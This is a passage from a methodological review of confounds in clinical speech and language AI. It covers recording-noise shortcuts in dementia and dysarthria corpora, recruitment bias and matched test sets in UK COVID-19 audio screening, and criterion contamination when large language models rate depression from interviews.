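The E-DAIC scores for the first second and the full recording are also suspiciously alike. They agree to two decimal places for all three feature sets before noise removal, and for two of the three afterwards. When Jouaiti and Ma trained on first seconds and tested on full recordings, the score was 0.75, as it was for that feature set in both other conditions. They conclude from such results that one second is enough. A simpler possibility is that a processing error gave the models the same audio each time, since it would be surprising if one second and a whole interview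 yielded such similar classifiers.

A fifth of TORGO's 15 speakers is three people. The corpus has many recordings of each, but a classifier's predictions for one person's recordings tend to be all right or all wrong. Random guesses would be right for all three speakers one time in eight. Schu and colleagues tested every TORGO speaker, and their experiment is much better evidence that the corpus has a problem.

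The MDVR-KCL scores show no effect before noise removal. Scores on silence are near the 0.5 expected from guessing, and scores on full recordings are well above it. After noise removal, one feature set's score on silence rises from 0.52 to 0.87, but this is probably chance because there are only about seven test speakers.

NeuroVoz is more interesting because its protocol specifies the same equipment and surroundings for everyone. *Continuous-Speech Parkinson's Disease Detection Using Acoustic and Inharmonicity Features* (2026) describes a quiet but not soundproof room and a headset microphone. A score of 0.71 corresponds to roughly 15 or 16 of 22 speakers classified correctly. Guessing would match or beat that 3% to 7% of the time, so the test is worth running again on all 112 speakers. The first-second result provides little evidence about NeuroVoz, since 90% of its recordings contain speech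 in the first second.

UCLASS shows that background sound can reveal where a recording was made. But Jouaiti and Ma don't report how many recordings came from each site, so it is hard to say how good a score of 0.89 is.

The effect is clear in the original Pitt recordings, UA-Speech and TORGO. It is small but consistent in ADReSSo, where Kopar and colleagues also classified non-speech segments better than chance. The evidence for NeuroVoz is suggestive, and the five-corpus study doesn't establish an effect for E-DAIC or MDVR-KCL.

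### Breathing and missed speech

One objection to all these experiments is that the "silence" may still contain sounds from the speaker. A speech detector can miss faint or slurred speech, and it does not normally classify breathing as speech. Either could be a real sign of the illness rather than a recording artifact, particularly in dysarthria, which can affect the muscles used for breathing.

The detector's settings affect how much speech is left in the segments labeled as silence. Jouaiti and Ma initially counted as silence any sound that their detector scored as less than 80% likely to be speech. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* used the same detector with its default threshold of 50%, and in spot checks it rarely classed speech as non-speech. A higher threshold leaves more doubtful sounds in the silence, and dysarthric speakers are likely to produce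 more of these sounds. Schu and colleagues instead used a speech recognizer to match each recording to its known text. This method may also place the boundaries between speech and silence less accurately when speech is slurred.

*The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* also examines a Chilean dataset of 21 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 18 controls, in which a human annotator had marked all the speech by hand, including coughs, laughs and sounds like "um". Classifiers trained on the remaining silence did about as well as those trained on silence found by the detector, with an average AUC of up to 0.75. Missed speech therefore can't explain the result, although quiet breathing still might. Different recording equipment is a more likely explanation. Ten of the 18 control recordings were in an audio format that none of the patient recordings used, and 16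 of the 21 patient recordings had a low sampling rate, compared with 2 of the control recordings.

In Pitt, the size of the effect is evidence against missed speech or breathing as the explanation. The silences gave higher accuracy than the participants' speech, and scraps of missed speech should not be more informative than the speech they came from. To explain the result, breathing would have to differ between almost every patient and almost every control in Pitt, but not in the Mandarin corpus. Missed speech and breathing are harder to exclude for UA-Speech and TORGO, where the most direct test would be to repeat the experiment on stretches in which a listener hears neither.

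### From silence to whole recordings

A model that can classify speakers from non-speech segments may not use those segments when it also has the speech. On TORGO, Schu and colleagues' support vector machine classified 88.9% of speakers correctly from non-speech segments but only 57.8% from complete recordings, which contain the same segments. Their auto-encoder network's accuracy rose from 71.1% on speech alone to 91.1% on complete recordings, so it probably did use the non-speech segments.

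Kopar and colleagues tried to measure this influence by training classifiers on ADReSSo recordings, then adding noise or artificial echo and counting how many diagnoses changed. Noise had the larger effect. When the classifier used an early layer of the speech network and received full recordings, added noise changed 51% of its diagnoses, while echo changed 8%. This happened even though the measured noise level did not differ significantly between patients and controls.

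A noise level that is the same in both groups cannot serve as a shortcut, so Kopar and colleagues demonstrate fragility, which is a separate problem. The original recordings had an average estimated signal-to-noise ratio above 75 dB, probably because the organizers had removed noise, and even the mildest added noise lowered it to 20 dB. A classifier may fail on such unfamiliar audio without having used noise to make a diagnosis.

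Measurements by Kopar and colleagues also show why a dataset may contain artifacts even if a model can't predict diagnosis from its non-speech segments. Echo is audible mainly when someone is speaking, and they could not recover their echo measure from non-speech segments. Yet the measure differed strongly between patients and controls in the ADReSSo training data. In the test data, the difference was smaller, in the opposite direction and not significant. A model could learn the echo during training, and testing it on non-speech segments would not reveal this. The non-speech test also can't be applied to features such as pitch, which exist only in speech, even though background noise can cause errors in measuring them.

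### Removing noise and equalizing volume

The simplest fix is to clean the recordings. Liu and colleagues used spectral gating, which estimates the level of steady noise in each frequency band and suppresses sound below that level. They then scaled each recording so that its loudest point reached a standard volume. Afterward, accuracy on Pitt fell from 98.9% to 63.1% for silence, from 90.3% to 77.4% for participants' speech, and from 97.2% to 82% for full recordings.

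The new score on silence is almost exactly what a classifier would get by always answering "Alzheimer's", so the network could no longer extract anything useful from the silence. On the Mandarin corpus, the same processing changed no score by more than 1.5 points. This control suggests that the cleaning does not destroy evidence of the illness. Because the team applied the two steps together, the experiment can't show which one was responsible for the new silence score.

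Equalizing volume alone is unlikely to be enough. Jouaiti and Ma found that loudness features dominated one of their TORGO models, so they scaled all the recordings to the same average power. The score on silence went from 0.90 to 0.92. Scaling doesn't change the character of a background sound such as a hum. In the Chilean dataset, removing noise alone also failed, but equalizing the volume and then removing noise brought the silence scores close to chance.

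Noise removal can also create a new shortcut, because it distorts speech slightly in a way that depends on the original noise. If patients and controls were recorded with different noise, their cleaned recordings will have different distortions. Amiri, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity*, using acted emotional speech so that they could control everything. They added a different background noise to each of four emotions, cleaned the recordings with modern enhancement networks, and trained a classifier on them. The classifier's accuracy was 59.3% on the original speech without added noise. When noise was added at 20 dB and then removed, accuracy was 75% or 76% if the same enhancement network cleaned both training and test data. The cleaned recordings can't contain more information about emotion than the originals, so the extra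 accuracy must come from traces of the noise.

Cleaning recordings may also make models less accurate on new patients. Sun and colleagues applied five enhancement methods to the original Pitt recordings and tested the resulting models on the Lu corpus. Cleaning the training and test recordings the same way worked better than cleaning only the training set, but no combination matched the macro F1 of 0.74 from leaving both alone. The test set had only 56 recordings, so small differences mean little. Cleaning also affected Kimi-Audio, a general-purpose audio model that was not trained on Pitt. After denoising, its F1 fell from 0.66 to 0.45 for controls and rose from 0.67 to 0.73 for patients, so it had become more likely to classify people as ill.

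Amiri and Kodrasi take the opposite approach and add noise, so that both groups have the same kinds. They take a healthy recording, s_h + n_h, and a patient's recording, s_p + n_p, where s is speech and n is noise, and add a scaled copy of each one's noise to the other:

healthy: s_h + n_h + α_h n_p

patient: s_p + n_p + α_p n_h

The scaling has to make each noise equally strong relative to the speech in both recordings. For the healthy speaker's noise, this requires

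P(s_h) / P(n_h) = P(s_p) / (α_p² P(n_h)),

where P is power, so α_p = √(P(s_p) / P(s_h)). By the same reasoning, α_h = √(P(s_h) / P(s_p)). In practice the noise has to come from the non-speech segments, repeated until they are long enough.

To test the method, they took clean recordings of 50 people with Parkinson's disease and 50 healthy speakers and gave each group its own background, such as a kitchen for one and a living room for the other. These are the accuracies for the frozen wav2vec 2.0 with noise at 20 dB:

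| Training data | Test with each group's own noise | Test on clean speech |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 98.1% | 70.3% |
| Noise exchanged, exact noise known | 78.0% | 77.5% |
| Noise exchanged, noise estimated from silence | 86.3% | 77.3% |

Without the repair, the classifier appears almost perfect when the noise is present but does much worse on clean speech. Exchanging the exact noise closes that gap and improves accuracy on clean speech. A team working with an existing corpus would have only estimates of the noise. Exchanging estimated noise improves accuracy on clean speech by nearly as much, but the remaining nine-point gap shows that the classifier still makes some use of the background.

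The method treats the background as a sound added to the speech, so it is not designed to correct differences in echo or in how microphones alter a voice. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* recommends using transcripts or manual annotations instead of acoustic features when recording conditions vary. For models that need audio, it recommends new datasets recorded under strictly controlled conditions.

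## COVID-19 audio screening: when recruitment supplies the signal

Controlled recording conditions do not protect a dataset if its sick and healthy volunteers arrive by different routes. The clearest example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when many teams tried to detect infection from a cough or voice recorded on a phone. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, found 93 papers by July 2022 that reported evidence for the idea. Of these, 75 gave an AUC or F1 above 0.75, and 44 gave one above 0.90. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random infected person above a random uninfected one, so 0.5 is chance.)

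In a prominent early study, *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings*, Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana (2020) collected coughs from 5,320 people through a website and reported detecting every infected person without symptoms. Pigoli, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning*, object that most of these volunteers reported their own infection status, and that it is unclear whether the people without symptoms were all absent from the model's training data. They also criticize a 2020 study by Brown and colleagues for taking uninfected volunteers from countries with few cases, because a model could then do well by recognizing how people from different countries speak.

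### The UK dataset

The UK Health Security Agency collected a large dataset to check such claims independently. *A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19* (Budd, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. Between March 2021 and March 2022, volunteers used their own phone or computer to answer questions about their symptoms on a web page. They then recorded a spoken sentence, three sharp "ha" breaths, one forced cough and three forced coughs in a row. The agency linked each person's recordings to their laboratory test.

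After quality checks, Coppock and colleagues had data from 67,842 people with PCR results, of whom 23,514 tested positive. They fixed their analyses and their training and test sets in advance, so they had little opportunity for the kind of selection that inflated scores on DAIC-WOZ.

Everyone followed the same recording procedure, but the volunteers came from two sources. REACT-1 was a survey that tested random samples of the population to estimate how many people were infected. Test and Trace was the government's testing service, mainly for people who had symptoms, had been near a known case or had a positive rapid test. The study needed the second source because a random sample contains few infected people, and at first its recruiters concentrated on those with positive results. Pigoli and colleagues give the outcome for the first 37,018 participants:

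| Recruitment route | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Test and Trace | 13,035 | 962 |
| REACT-1 | 164 | 22,857 |

A participant's recruitment route alone is enough to classify 97% of these people correctly. An audio model does not receive the route, but it can pick up audible differences between the two groups. In the full dataset, 91% of infected participants reported respiratory symptoms, compared with 21% of the others.

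### How recruitment creates a link

Coppock and colleagues explain the problem with a causal diagram. In it, infection causes symptoms and may also cause an "acoustic signature", a change in the voice or cough that the person would not notice. Symptoms and signature both affect the recording. Infection and symptoms also affect enrollment, because people with symptoms went for tests and people who tested positive received invitations to enroll.

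Enrollment is therefore a *collider*, a variable with two or more causes. Because a dataset contains only enrolled people, analyzing it can create or strengthen a link between the causes of enrollment.

An invented example shows how recruitment can create a link between hoarseness and infection. In a population of 10,000, 1,000 people have the virus, and 20% of both infected and uninfected people are hoarse. Half of the hoarse people and 5% of the others get tested. A study enrolls everyone who tests positive, then adds an equal number of uninfected people from a random survey.

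| | Population, infected | Population, not infected | Study, infected | Study, not infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoarse | 200 | 1,800 | 100 | 28 |
| Not hoarse | 800 | 7,200 | 40 | 112 |

In the population, 10% of people have the virus, whether or not they are hoarse. In the study, 78% of hoarse participants have it, compared with 26% of the others. A model that detects only hoarseness would correctly classify 212 of the 280 participants, or 76%, and would do equally well on new participants recruited in the same way.

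COVID-19 causes symptoms, so selection in the UK study exaggerated an existing link between infection and symptoms. The correlation between infection and having any symptoms was 0.66 among participants. Coppock and colleagues compare this with 0.15 in an illustrative general population, where 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people have symptoms.

That comparison makes the effect of selection look larger than it is, because the correlation also depends on how common infection is. About 35% of the participants had the virus, compared with 2% of the illustrative population. If 35% of the population had it too, the correlation there would be about 0.45. AUC doesn't depend on how common infection is, and a single yes-or-no question about symptoms has an AUC of 0.85 among participants and 0.73 in the general population.

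### Matching the test set

The main audio model was a transformer pretrained on about two million audio clips. With a random split into training and test data, it reached an AUC of 0.846 on the spoken sentence, the best result for any of the four recordings. This is as good as the results in many earlier papers, but no better than the result from using the single question about symptoms.

To find out whether the model detected anything else, Coppock and colleagues built a **matched test set**, in which infected and uninfected people have the same distribution of the measured confounders:

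1. Sort the people in the test data into groups that share a recruitment route, a ten-year age band, a gender, and the same answers about cough, sore throat, shortness of breath, runny or blocked nose, asthma, and having at least one symptom.
2. In each group, count the infected people, n₊, and the uninfected people, n₋.
3. Keep m = min(n₊, n₋) people of each kind, chosen at random, and discard the rest.
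4. Combine what remains of all the groups.

Every remaining group then has m infected people out of 2m, so

P(infected | group) = m / 2m = 1/2,

and none of the matched variables can help to predict infection. In the invented study, matching on hoarseness would keep 28 people of each kind among the hoarse and 40 of each kind among the others. The hoarseness rule would be right for 68 of these 136 people, which is chance.

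The price is a smaller test set. Matching cut the UK test data from 11,121 people to 1,814. Bailey and Plumbley's gender balancing on DAIC-WOZ changed the training data, but here the same trained model simply faces a different test:

| Test set | AUC, spoken sentence |
|---|---|
| Random split | 0.846 |
| Designed to be difficult, with unfamiliar places, languages and ethnic groups | 0.800 |
| People who joined after November 2021 | 0.818 |
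| Matched | 0.619 |
| Matched, people who joined after November 2021 | 0.621 |

(The random split has its own training set, and the other rows share one.) Testing on unfamiliar places or a later period is a common way to check whether a model generalizes. Neither test exposed the problem, because in both test sets infected people were still much more likely to have symptoms. After matching, the coughs had even lower AUCs than the sentence, at 0.56 for the single cough and 0.58 for three.

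A model trained on unmatched data may rely on the easy cue that symptoms provide and never learn a subtler one, so Coppock and colleagues also trained the model on 5,198 matched people. Its AUC on the matched test set rose only to 0.635. But the matched training set was much smaller, so this result doesn't rule out a subtle signature that takes more data to learn.

### What explains the remaining 0.62?

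An AUC of 0.62 is clearly above chance, but matching removes only differences in the variables that researchers match on. Fever, fatigue, headache and loss of smell were in the questionnaire but not among the matched symptoms. Pigoli and colleagues gave a simple model the questionnaire and background data without audio, and it scored 0.59 on a slightly larger version of the matched test set. A simple audio model scored 0.60. The unmatched answers evidently contained information about infection, and some of the symptoms they reported, such as fatigue, might be audible.

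Other differences went unmeasured. Budd and colleagues warn that many participants, especially those from Test and Trace, may have known their result before recording. This could have affected their mood, behavior and where they recorded. Someone isolating in a bedroom might record different background sound, a cue like those in the dementia and dysarthria corpora.

The team tried two ways to find out whether such confounders explain the remaining score. The details are in the supplementary notes to the preprint (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023).

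The first method uses classifiers designed to be too weak to learn a real COVID-19 signature. The team reduced each recording's 6,373 acoustic measurements to at most 14 numbers, chosen to capture how the recordings of *uninfected* people vary. With 14 numbers, a classifier could barely distinguish coughing from laughing, which the team assumed was easier than detecting COVID-19. They therefore attributed the weak classifiers' correct answers to confounding, and removed the people these classifiers had labelled correctly from the matched test set. The main model's balanced accuracy, the average of its recall for the two classes, fell from 0.59 to 0.51.

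This is weak evidence of confounding. If two models tend to classify the same people correctly, removing the people one model gets right will lower the other's score, even if both detect a real effect of the disease. The team compared the result with removing people at random, but that doesn't address this problem.

In the second method, Coppock and colleagues replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person, which should remove any signature specific to COVID-19. The AUC of a simple audio model fell from 0.60 to 0.55, and the team attributed the remaining signal to unmeasured confounders. But the most similar recording may come from someone who is equally congested from a different virus, so a real effect of illness that is not specific to COVID-19 could survive the replacement. The team calls the results of both methods inconclusive.

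### Should symptoms count as signal?

The strongest objection to the matched test is that it removes real signal by matching on symptoms that COVID-19 causes, such as coughs and sore throats. These symptoms are part of how the infection changes the voice, so a model that detects them is detecting the disease. Age is different because it can affect both a person's voice and their chance of enrolling independently of the infection.

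Coppock and colleagues reply that an audio test must add information beyond what people can already report. Someone with a new cough usually knows it, and asking them is simpler than detecting the cough from a recording. Symptoms also affect who enrolls, so the link between symptoms and infection in the study will not hold elsewhere. They accept exceptions for passive monitoring, where nobody is answering questions, and for cases where people have a reason to answer falsely.

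The reply is convincing for most screening, and matching is less drastic than the objection suggests. Matching balances whether infected and uninfected people have a cough, but not how the cough sounds. If COVID-19 coughs had a distinctive sound, a model could still use it to tell infected from uninfected people who all have coughs. The matched set is well suited to testing this, since 93% of the people in it have symptoms. It is less useful for testing claims about people without symptoms, because it includes only about 63 who are infected.

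Still, an AUC from matched data doesn't predict how a test would perform in use, where infected people are more likely than others to have symptoms. To estimate that performance, the team drew a simulated general population from its test data, balanced for age and gender, in which 65% of infected people had symptoms. They then compared the audio model with one that used questionnaire answers and personal details, and with one that used both kinds of input.

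| Uninfected people with symptoms | Questionnaire | Audio | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.797 | 0.746 | 0.819 |
| 20% | 0.757 | 0.733 | 0.787 |
| 30% | 0.733 | 0.716 | 0.761 |

Audio alone does worse than the questionnaire in all three populations. In the middle population, it does about as well as the single yes-or-no question. Adding audio to the questionnaire raises the AUC by 0.02 to 0.03, and in the middle population this gain is far too consistent to be chance. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong if readers take it to mean that audio adds nothing.

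But the gain may not come from a hidden acoustic signature. The questionnaire model did not use fever, fatigue, headache or loss of smell, so adding a few questions might have produced the same improvement. The simulated population was also drawn from the same study, so unmeasured differences between the recruitment routes could still help the audio model.

The questionnaire model's lead over audio was larger in COVID-19 Sounds, a separate dataset for which it did use fever, headache and loss of smell. It scored 0.81, against 0.68 for Coppock and colleagues' audio model and 0.66 for the audio model of the team that published the data. Early in the pandemic, *Artificial intelligence enabled preliminary diagnosis for COVID-19 from voice cues and questionnaires* (Shimon, Shafat and colleagues, 2021) made a similar comparison, reporting 80% accuracy from coughs and vowel sounds and 83% from six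 questions about symptoms.

Whether any of these tests is worth using also depends on the consequences of its errors. Coppock and colleagues calculate the expected benefit per test. If a missed case causes no extra infections beyond those it would have caused without testing, their formula reduces to

benefit = π (R − ε) × sensitivity − (1 − π) ε × (1 − specificity),

where π is the share of people infected, R is the number of infections prevented when an infected person isolates, and ε is the cost of isolating one person, in the same units. Sensitivity is recall for infected people, and specificity is recall for uninfected people.

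In the illustrative population, the yes-or-no question has a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.80, with π = 0.02 and R = 1. If isolating one person is considered as harmful as 0.02 infections, the net benefit is equivalent to preventing about 9 infections per 1,000 tests. If it is considered as harmful as 0.2 infections, the net benefit is negative, and it would be better not to isolate people based on this question. In the team's own calculations, neither the questionnaire nor its combination with audio was best under all conditions.

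### Later work

The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2024, with the same main results as the 2023 preprint. Other researchers have since used its matched data as a benchmark, for example in *Towards reliable respiratory disease diagnosis based on cough sounds and vision transformers* (2024).

*Correspondence Is Not Transfer* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found little signal after matching. Simple classifiers on the outputs of three pretrained audio networks reached AUCs of 0.54, 0.54 and 0.58 on the matched test set. The networks were not retrained, and fine-tuning them might have given higher scores. In the main training data, recruitment route alone predicted infection with an AUC of 0.997, but He and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove that audio models use it.

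They also tested whether training the networks to match each recording with the right person's profile (symptoms, age and sex) makes their outputs more useful. Across four datasets, three on COVID-19 and one on tuberculosis, this training made it easier to find the right profile for a recording. It did not consistently improve diagnosis compared with training on profiles from other people of the same sex and disease status. Of the 12 differences in AUC, five were positive and seven negative, and none was clearly different from zero.

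Matching participants after recruitment can't add people the study never enrolled. Pigoli and colleagues recommend checking for imbalances during data collection and making an extra effort to enroll underrepresented groups, in this case people with symptoms who tested negative. The UK study broadened its recruitment in November 2021, when its Test and Trace recruiters began inviting a random sample of people regardless of their test result. About 14% of the participants who joined after that month ended up in a matched test set, compared with 5% of those who joined earlier. The increase suggests that broader recruitment gives researchers more people they can compare fairly, though changing infection rates may explain some of it.

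## Large language models scored on interviews that ask about the symptoms

Nearly all the models in the cases so far learned from labelled examples. Researchers can instead give a general-purpose language model a transcript and written instructions (a prompt) to rate the person's depression, without training it on labelled examples. If the model has never received a corpus's labels, it can't have learned a shortcut from them.

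A large language model may score well on these interviews without having learned a shortcut. If the interviewer asks about the symptoms of depression one by one, the answers nearly determine the score, and a model that only tallies them will appear to assess depression very well.

### Criterion contamination

In a validation study, the criterion is the score against which researchers judge a prediction. **Criterion contamination** is inflated agreement between the two that arises when both draw on the same information. Psychologists have warned about it since at least the 1940s. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*. In what they call a **mirror** evaluation, the model predicts a score from answers to questions that directly match the symptoms that the score measures. In a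 **non-mirror** evaluation, the model predicts the same score from language about something else, such as the person's life history.

Several mirror studies report very high scores. In one, 236 patients answered the questions of a standard depression rating scale, and language models predicted the scale score from those answers, explaining up to 69% of its variance. In another, GPT-4 Turbo's predictions correlated 0.70 with the PHQ-9 scores of 963 patients who had written about their depression. By contrast, a model that predicted depression from Facebook updates reached a correlation of 0.37. These studies used different people, scores and models, so the gap in their results could have many causes.

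### Two interviews with the same students

Li and colleagues therefore kept the people, the score and the models the same and varied only the language. They recruited 110 university students, who filled in the PHQ-9 and then had two interviews with a trainee clinical psychologist. The first was a life-history interview with 31 broad questions about education and work, relationships, sleep, eating and exercise, physical and mental health, and coping. The second was a structured depression interview with ten yes-or-no questions about the past two weeks, based on the diagnostic criteria for major depression. The interviewer scored each answer 0 or 1, for a total of 0 to 10.

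The team gave three models, all now old, one transcript and one symptom at a time. The team instructed them to look for evidence from the past two weeks, quote it, rate their confidence, and answer "no" if the symptom never came up. The predicted total was the number of "yes" answers. The team also prompted the models with the PHQ-9's own questions to compare them with the questionnaire. The table gives the correlations.

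| Model | Interview score, from structured interview (mirror) | Interview score, from life history (non-mirror) | PHQ-9, from structured interview | PHQ-9, from life history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The models almost reproduce the interviewer's score when given the structured interview. That advantage disappears when their scores are compared with a questionnaire that the students completed separately.

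The life-history predictions are much better at ranking people than at identifying symptoms. Students had an average of 1.83 of the ten symptoms, so answering "no" for every symptom would be right 82% of the time. The models were right 76% to 79% of the time. The models' symptom totals still correlated with the interview score, since a total can be roughly right even if the model picks the wrong symptoms.

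### Agreement between raters and validity

A structured interview is an imperfect measure. A student may misunderstand a question, play down a symptom, or have an unusually bad day. Write the interviewer's score as S = D + e, where D is the student's actual level of depression and e is everything this particular interview got wrong. A model that receives the same answers inherits the same e. If it also makes some scoring errors of its own, u, its score is

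M = S + u = D + e + u.

The correlation between M and S is high when u is small, even if e is large. It measures what psychologists call reliability, which here is how closely two raters agree about the same set of answers. A correlation of 0.90 is about what we would expect from a competent second rater. Human raters of these interviews also agreed closely, with a median coefficient of 0.93 for single questions.

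Validity is the question of whether the score reflects D, and testing it requires a measure with different errors. The PHQ-9 score, Q, is one. If the model's own errors u are unrelated to S and Q, then

corr(M, Q) = corr(M, S) × corr(S, Q).

The interview score and the questionnaire correlate 0.58 in this sample, so a model that is just a slightly noisy copy of the interviewer should reach 0.90 × 0.58 = 0.52 against the questionnaire. GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.53. (The match is only approximate evidence, because the second set of predictions came from a different prompt.)

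The same calculation for the life-history interview gives 0.57 × 0.58 = 0.33, but the observed correlation is 0.55. The life-history ratings must therefore contain information about the questionnaire score that the structured interview score lacks. The correlations between the life-history rating, the structured interview score and the questionnaire score all lie between 0.55 and 0.58, as expected if all three measure the same thing about equally well.

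### Is the mirror score really inflated?

One could object that the structured interview contains more information. One student described healthy eating habits in the life-history interview, then reported a change in appetite when asked about it directly. If a model answers "no" for that student based on the first interview, its answer is consistent with what the student said there. On this view, the difference in what the interviews cover explains the gap between 0.57 and 0.90 without contamination.

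*Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025), a study of people at risk of schizophrenia, offers some support. It reports that structured symptom interviews gave more accurate ratings than open interviews for symptoms that patients have to describe themselves, but made no difference for symptoms that a clinician observes.

The structured interview did not predict the students' questionnaire scores better on the ordinary correlations in the table, as it should have if coverage were the whole explanation. It did slightly better for all three models on rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the scores: 0.61 against 0.55 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.62 against 0.53 for GPT-4o, and 0.58 against 0.47 for LLaMA-3. Asking about symptoms directly may therefore be somewhat more informative, but the advantage is far smaller than the gap between 0.90 and 0.57.

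The questionnaire also limits the comparison. Even a perfect copy of the interviewer's score would correlate only 0.58 with the questionnaire, which leaves little room for the structured interview to show an advantage. With 108 completed questionnaires, each correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.13, so the comparison could miss a moderate true difference.

The life-history interview also includes questions about symptoms. In about 97% of the cases analyzed, the interviewer asked directly about sleep and appetite. Other questions covered mental health history, including whether the student had ever seen a doctor or mental health provider for an emotional or behavioral disorder. Li and colleagues tested the effect of symptom questions by leaving one symptom at a time out of the total score. Leaving out appetite barely changed the correlation, and leaving out sleep lowered it by about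 0.04. But this method leaves the answers about the symptom in the transcript, where they can still affect the rest of the score. The models often inferred fatigue from answers about sleep quality, for example. Deleting those answers and running the models again would be a stricter test.

The students were also mostly healthy, with an average age of 20. Correlations tend to be lower in groups where few people are severely ill, so they might be higher among clinic patients. It is unknown whether the mirror and non-mirror correlations would rise by the same amount.

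### Where DAIC-WOZ falls

The DAIC-WOZ labels come from a questionnaire that participants completed before the interview, so the corpus does not have criterion contamination in the strict sense. But Ellie asks about sleep, past diagnoses and therapy, and some participants come close to saying whether they are depressed. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) therefore groups the corpus with language elicited in a clinical assessment rather than with everyday language such as text messages.

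Lin provides the best evidence on how prompted models behave on DAIC-WOZ, applying 11 open-weight models to all 189 interviews. Lin varied the instructions, the answer format, the scoring and the part of the transcript to produce 880 "raters". The average rating from 330 of them explained 53% of the variance in PHQ-8 scores, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.73. That correlation is well above the 0.55 from the students' life histories and close to the 0.70 for patients who had written about their depression. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because averaging many raters removes noise and DAIC-WOZ has a larger share of people with high scores, but they suggest that the corpus lies closer to the mirror end than its use of a separate questionnaire would imply.

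*COMPASS 2.0* (Lin, 2026) measured how closely each stretch of a participant's speech resembled each item of the PHQ-8 and a PTSD checklist. The question Ellie had just asked explained a median of 11% of the variation in these symptom scores, compared with 4% for who was speaking. Participants who heard different questions can therefore get different average scores even if they are equally depressed.

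Ishikawa and Duke found a similar dependence on topic in a trained text classifier. They compared passages that were dense with talk of symptoms to other passages from the same E-DAIC participants. The classifier's estimated probability of depression was 0.42 higher on the symptom-dense passages, while an audio model's estimate hardly changed. A sensible reader would also react to talk of symptoms, and the comparison doesn't show whether the classifier ranks people correctly. But it is evidence against the idea that the classifier detects a subtle style of speaking that marks depressed people regardless of topic.

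### Prompted models with and without Ellie's lines

Studies of prompted models use different parts of the interview. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Anxiety, Depression, and Stress Detection* (2025) describes removing Ellie's side from 142 DAIC-WOZ transcripts, and *A Multi-Agent Audit Framework for High-Stakes Reasoning* (2026) does the same for 184. Ishikawa and Duke gave their model both sides, and *Dep-LLM* also uses the interview dialogue. Lin tried participants' words alone, Ellie's words alone, and both together.

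Given only Ellie's words, the prompted models reached a median AUC of 0.59. This is weak compared with the results of trained interviewer-only models on the development split, which is consistent with the idea that the trained models learn from the labels which of Ellie's prompts to rely on. Lin's models had at most 21 billion parameters and answered without writing out any reasoning, so a stronger model might infer more from Ellie's questions.

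Lin then ran the same procedure on participants' words alone from the 86 E-DAIC interviews in which software controlled Ellie. The median AUC was 0.78, slightly higher than the 0.75 for the original interviews. Prompted models evidently don't need a human operator to steer the conversation. Ishikawa and Duke had obtained an AUC of 0.83 from full conversations. Lin's result makes it more likely that most of that performance came from what participants said, although Ishikawa and Duke used a larger model.

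Ratings can still be untrustworthy when a model avoids the prompt shortcut. Two of Lin's models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had nearly the same AUC in their typical set-ups, but one would flag 24 people in 100 and the other 80. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points. The ratings also tracked PTSD symptoms about as closely as depression, and talkative participants were flagged more often than their PHQ-8 scores would predict. A prompted model can therefore rely on something other than the intended evidence without having learned to do so from the corpus.

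Labels can also influence a prompted system through its developers. *Dep-LLM* describes a method that needs no training. A language model sorts the interview into themes such as family, work and medical history, judges each theme, and combines the judgments according to its confidence. The paper compares this method with commercial models on the 47 DAIC-WOZ test interviews. The first two columns of counts are calculated from the published F1 scores.

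| System | Depressed people found, of 14 | False alarms, of 33 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12 | 12 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 9 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 7 | 0.76 |
| Grok 4.3 | 10 | 9 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8 | 8 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3 12B, simple prompt | 11 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Dep-LLM method | 10 | 3 | 0.82 |

GPT-5.5, Gemini and DeepSeek each made 14 errors, the same number as a program that labels nobody as depressed. The systems differ mostly in their false alarms, which depend heavily on the cut-off each model uses. Ishikawa and Duke's model ranked people well, but the best cut-off for its stated probability of depression was about 0.15, not 0.5.

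The 0.82 is also the best result from 21 underlying models, all scored on these same 47 people. With the other 20, the method's macro F1 ranged from 0.53 to 0.77. On E-DAIC, the version with Gemma classified 42 of 56 people correctly, only one more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Choosing the best of 21 models by its test score fits the system to the test set, even though no model learned from the labels.

### Diagnoses that participants disclose

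Deleting Ellie's lines does not remove participants' own statements about past diagnoses and treatment. None of the studies described here seems to have masked those statements and rescored the models.

An experiment in *Dep-LLM* that leaves out one theme at a time comes closest to testing whether the system relies on mentions of a past diagnosis. Without the medical history theme, the system found 8 of the 14 depressed people instead of 10 and raised 4 false alarms instead of 3, so macro F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.73. One would expect a past diagnosis to appear under this theme, but the theme also covers other health problems, and a diagnosis could equally appear under "mental state". The change also amounts to only three people, which is too few to support much of a conclusion.

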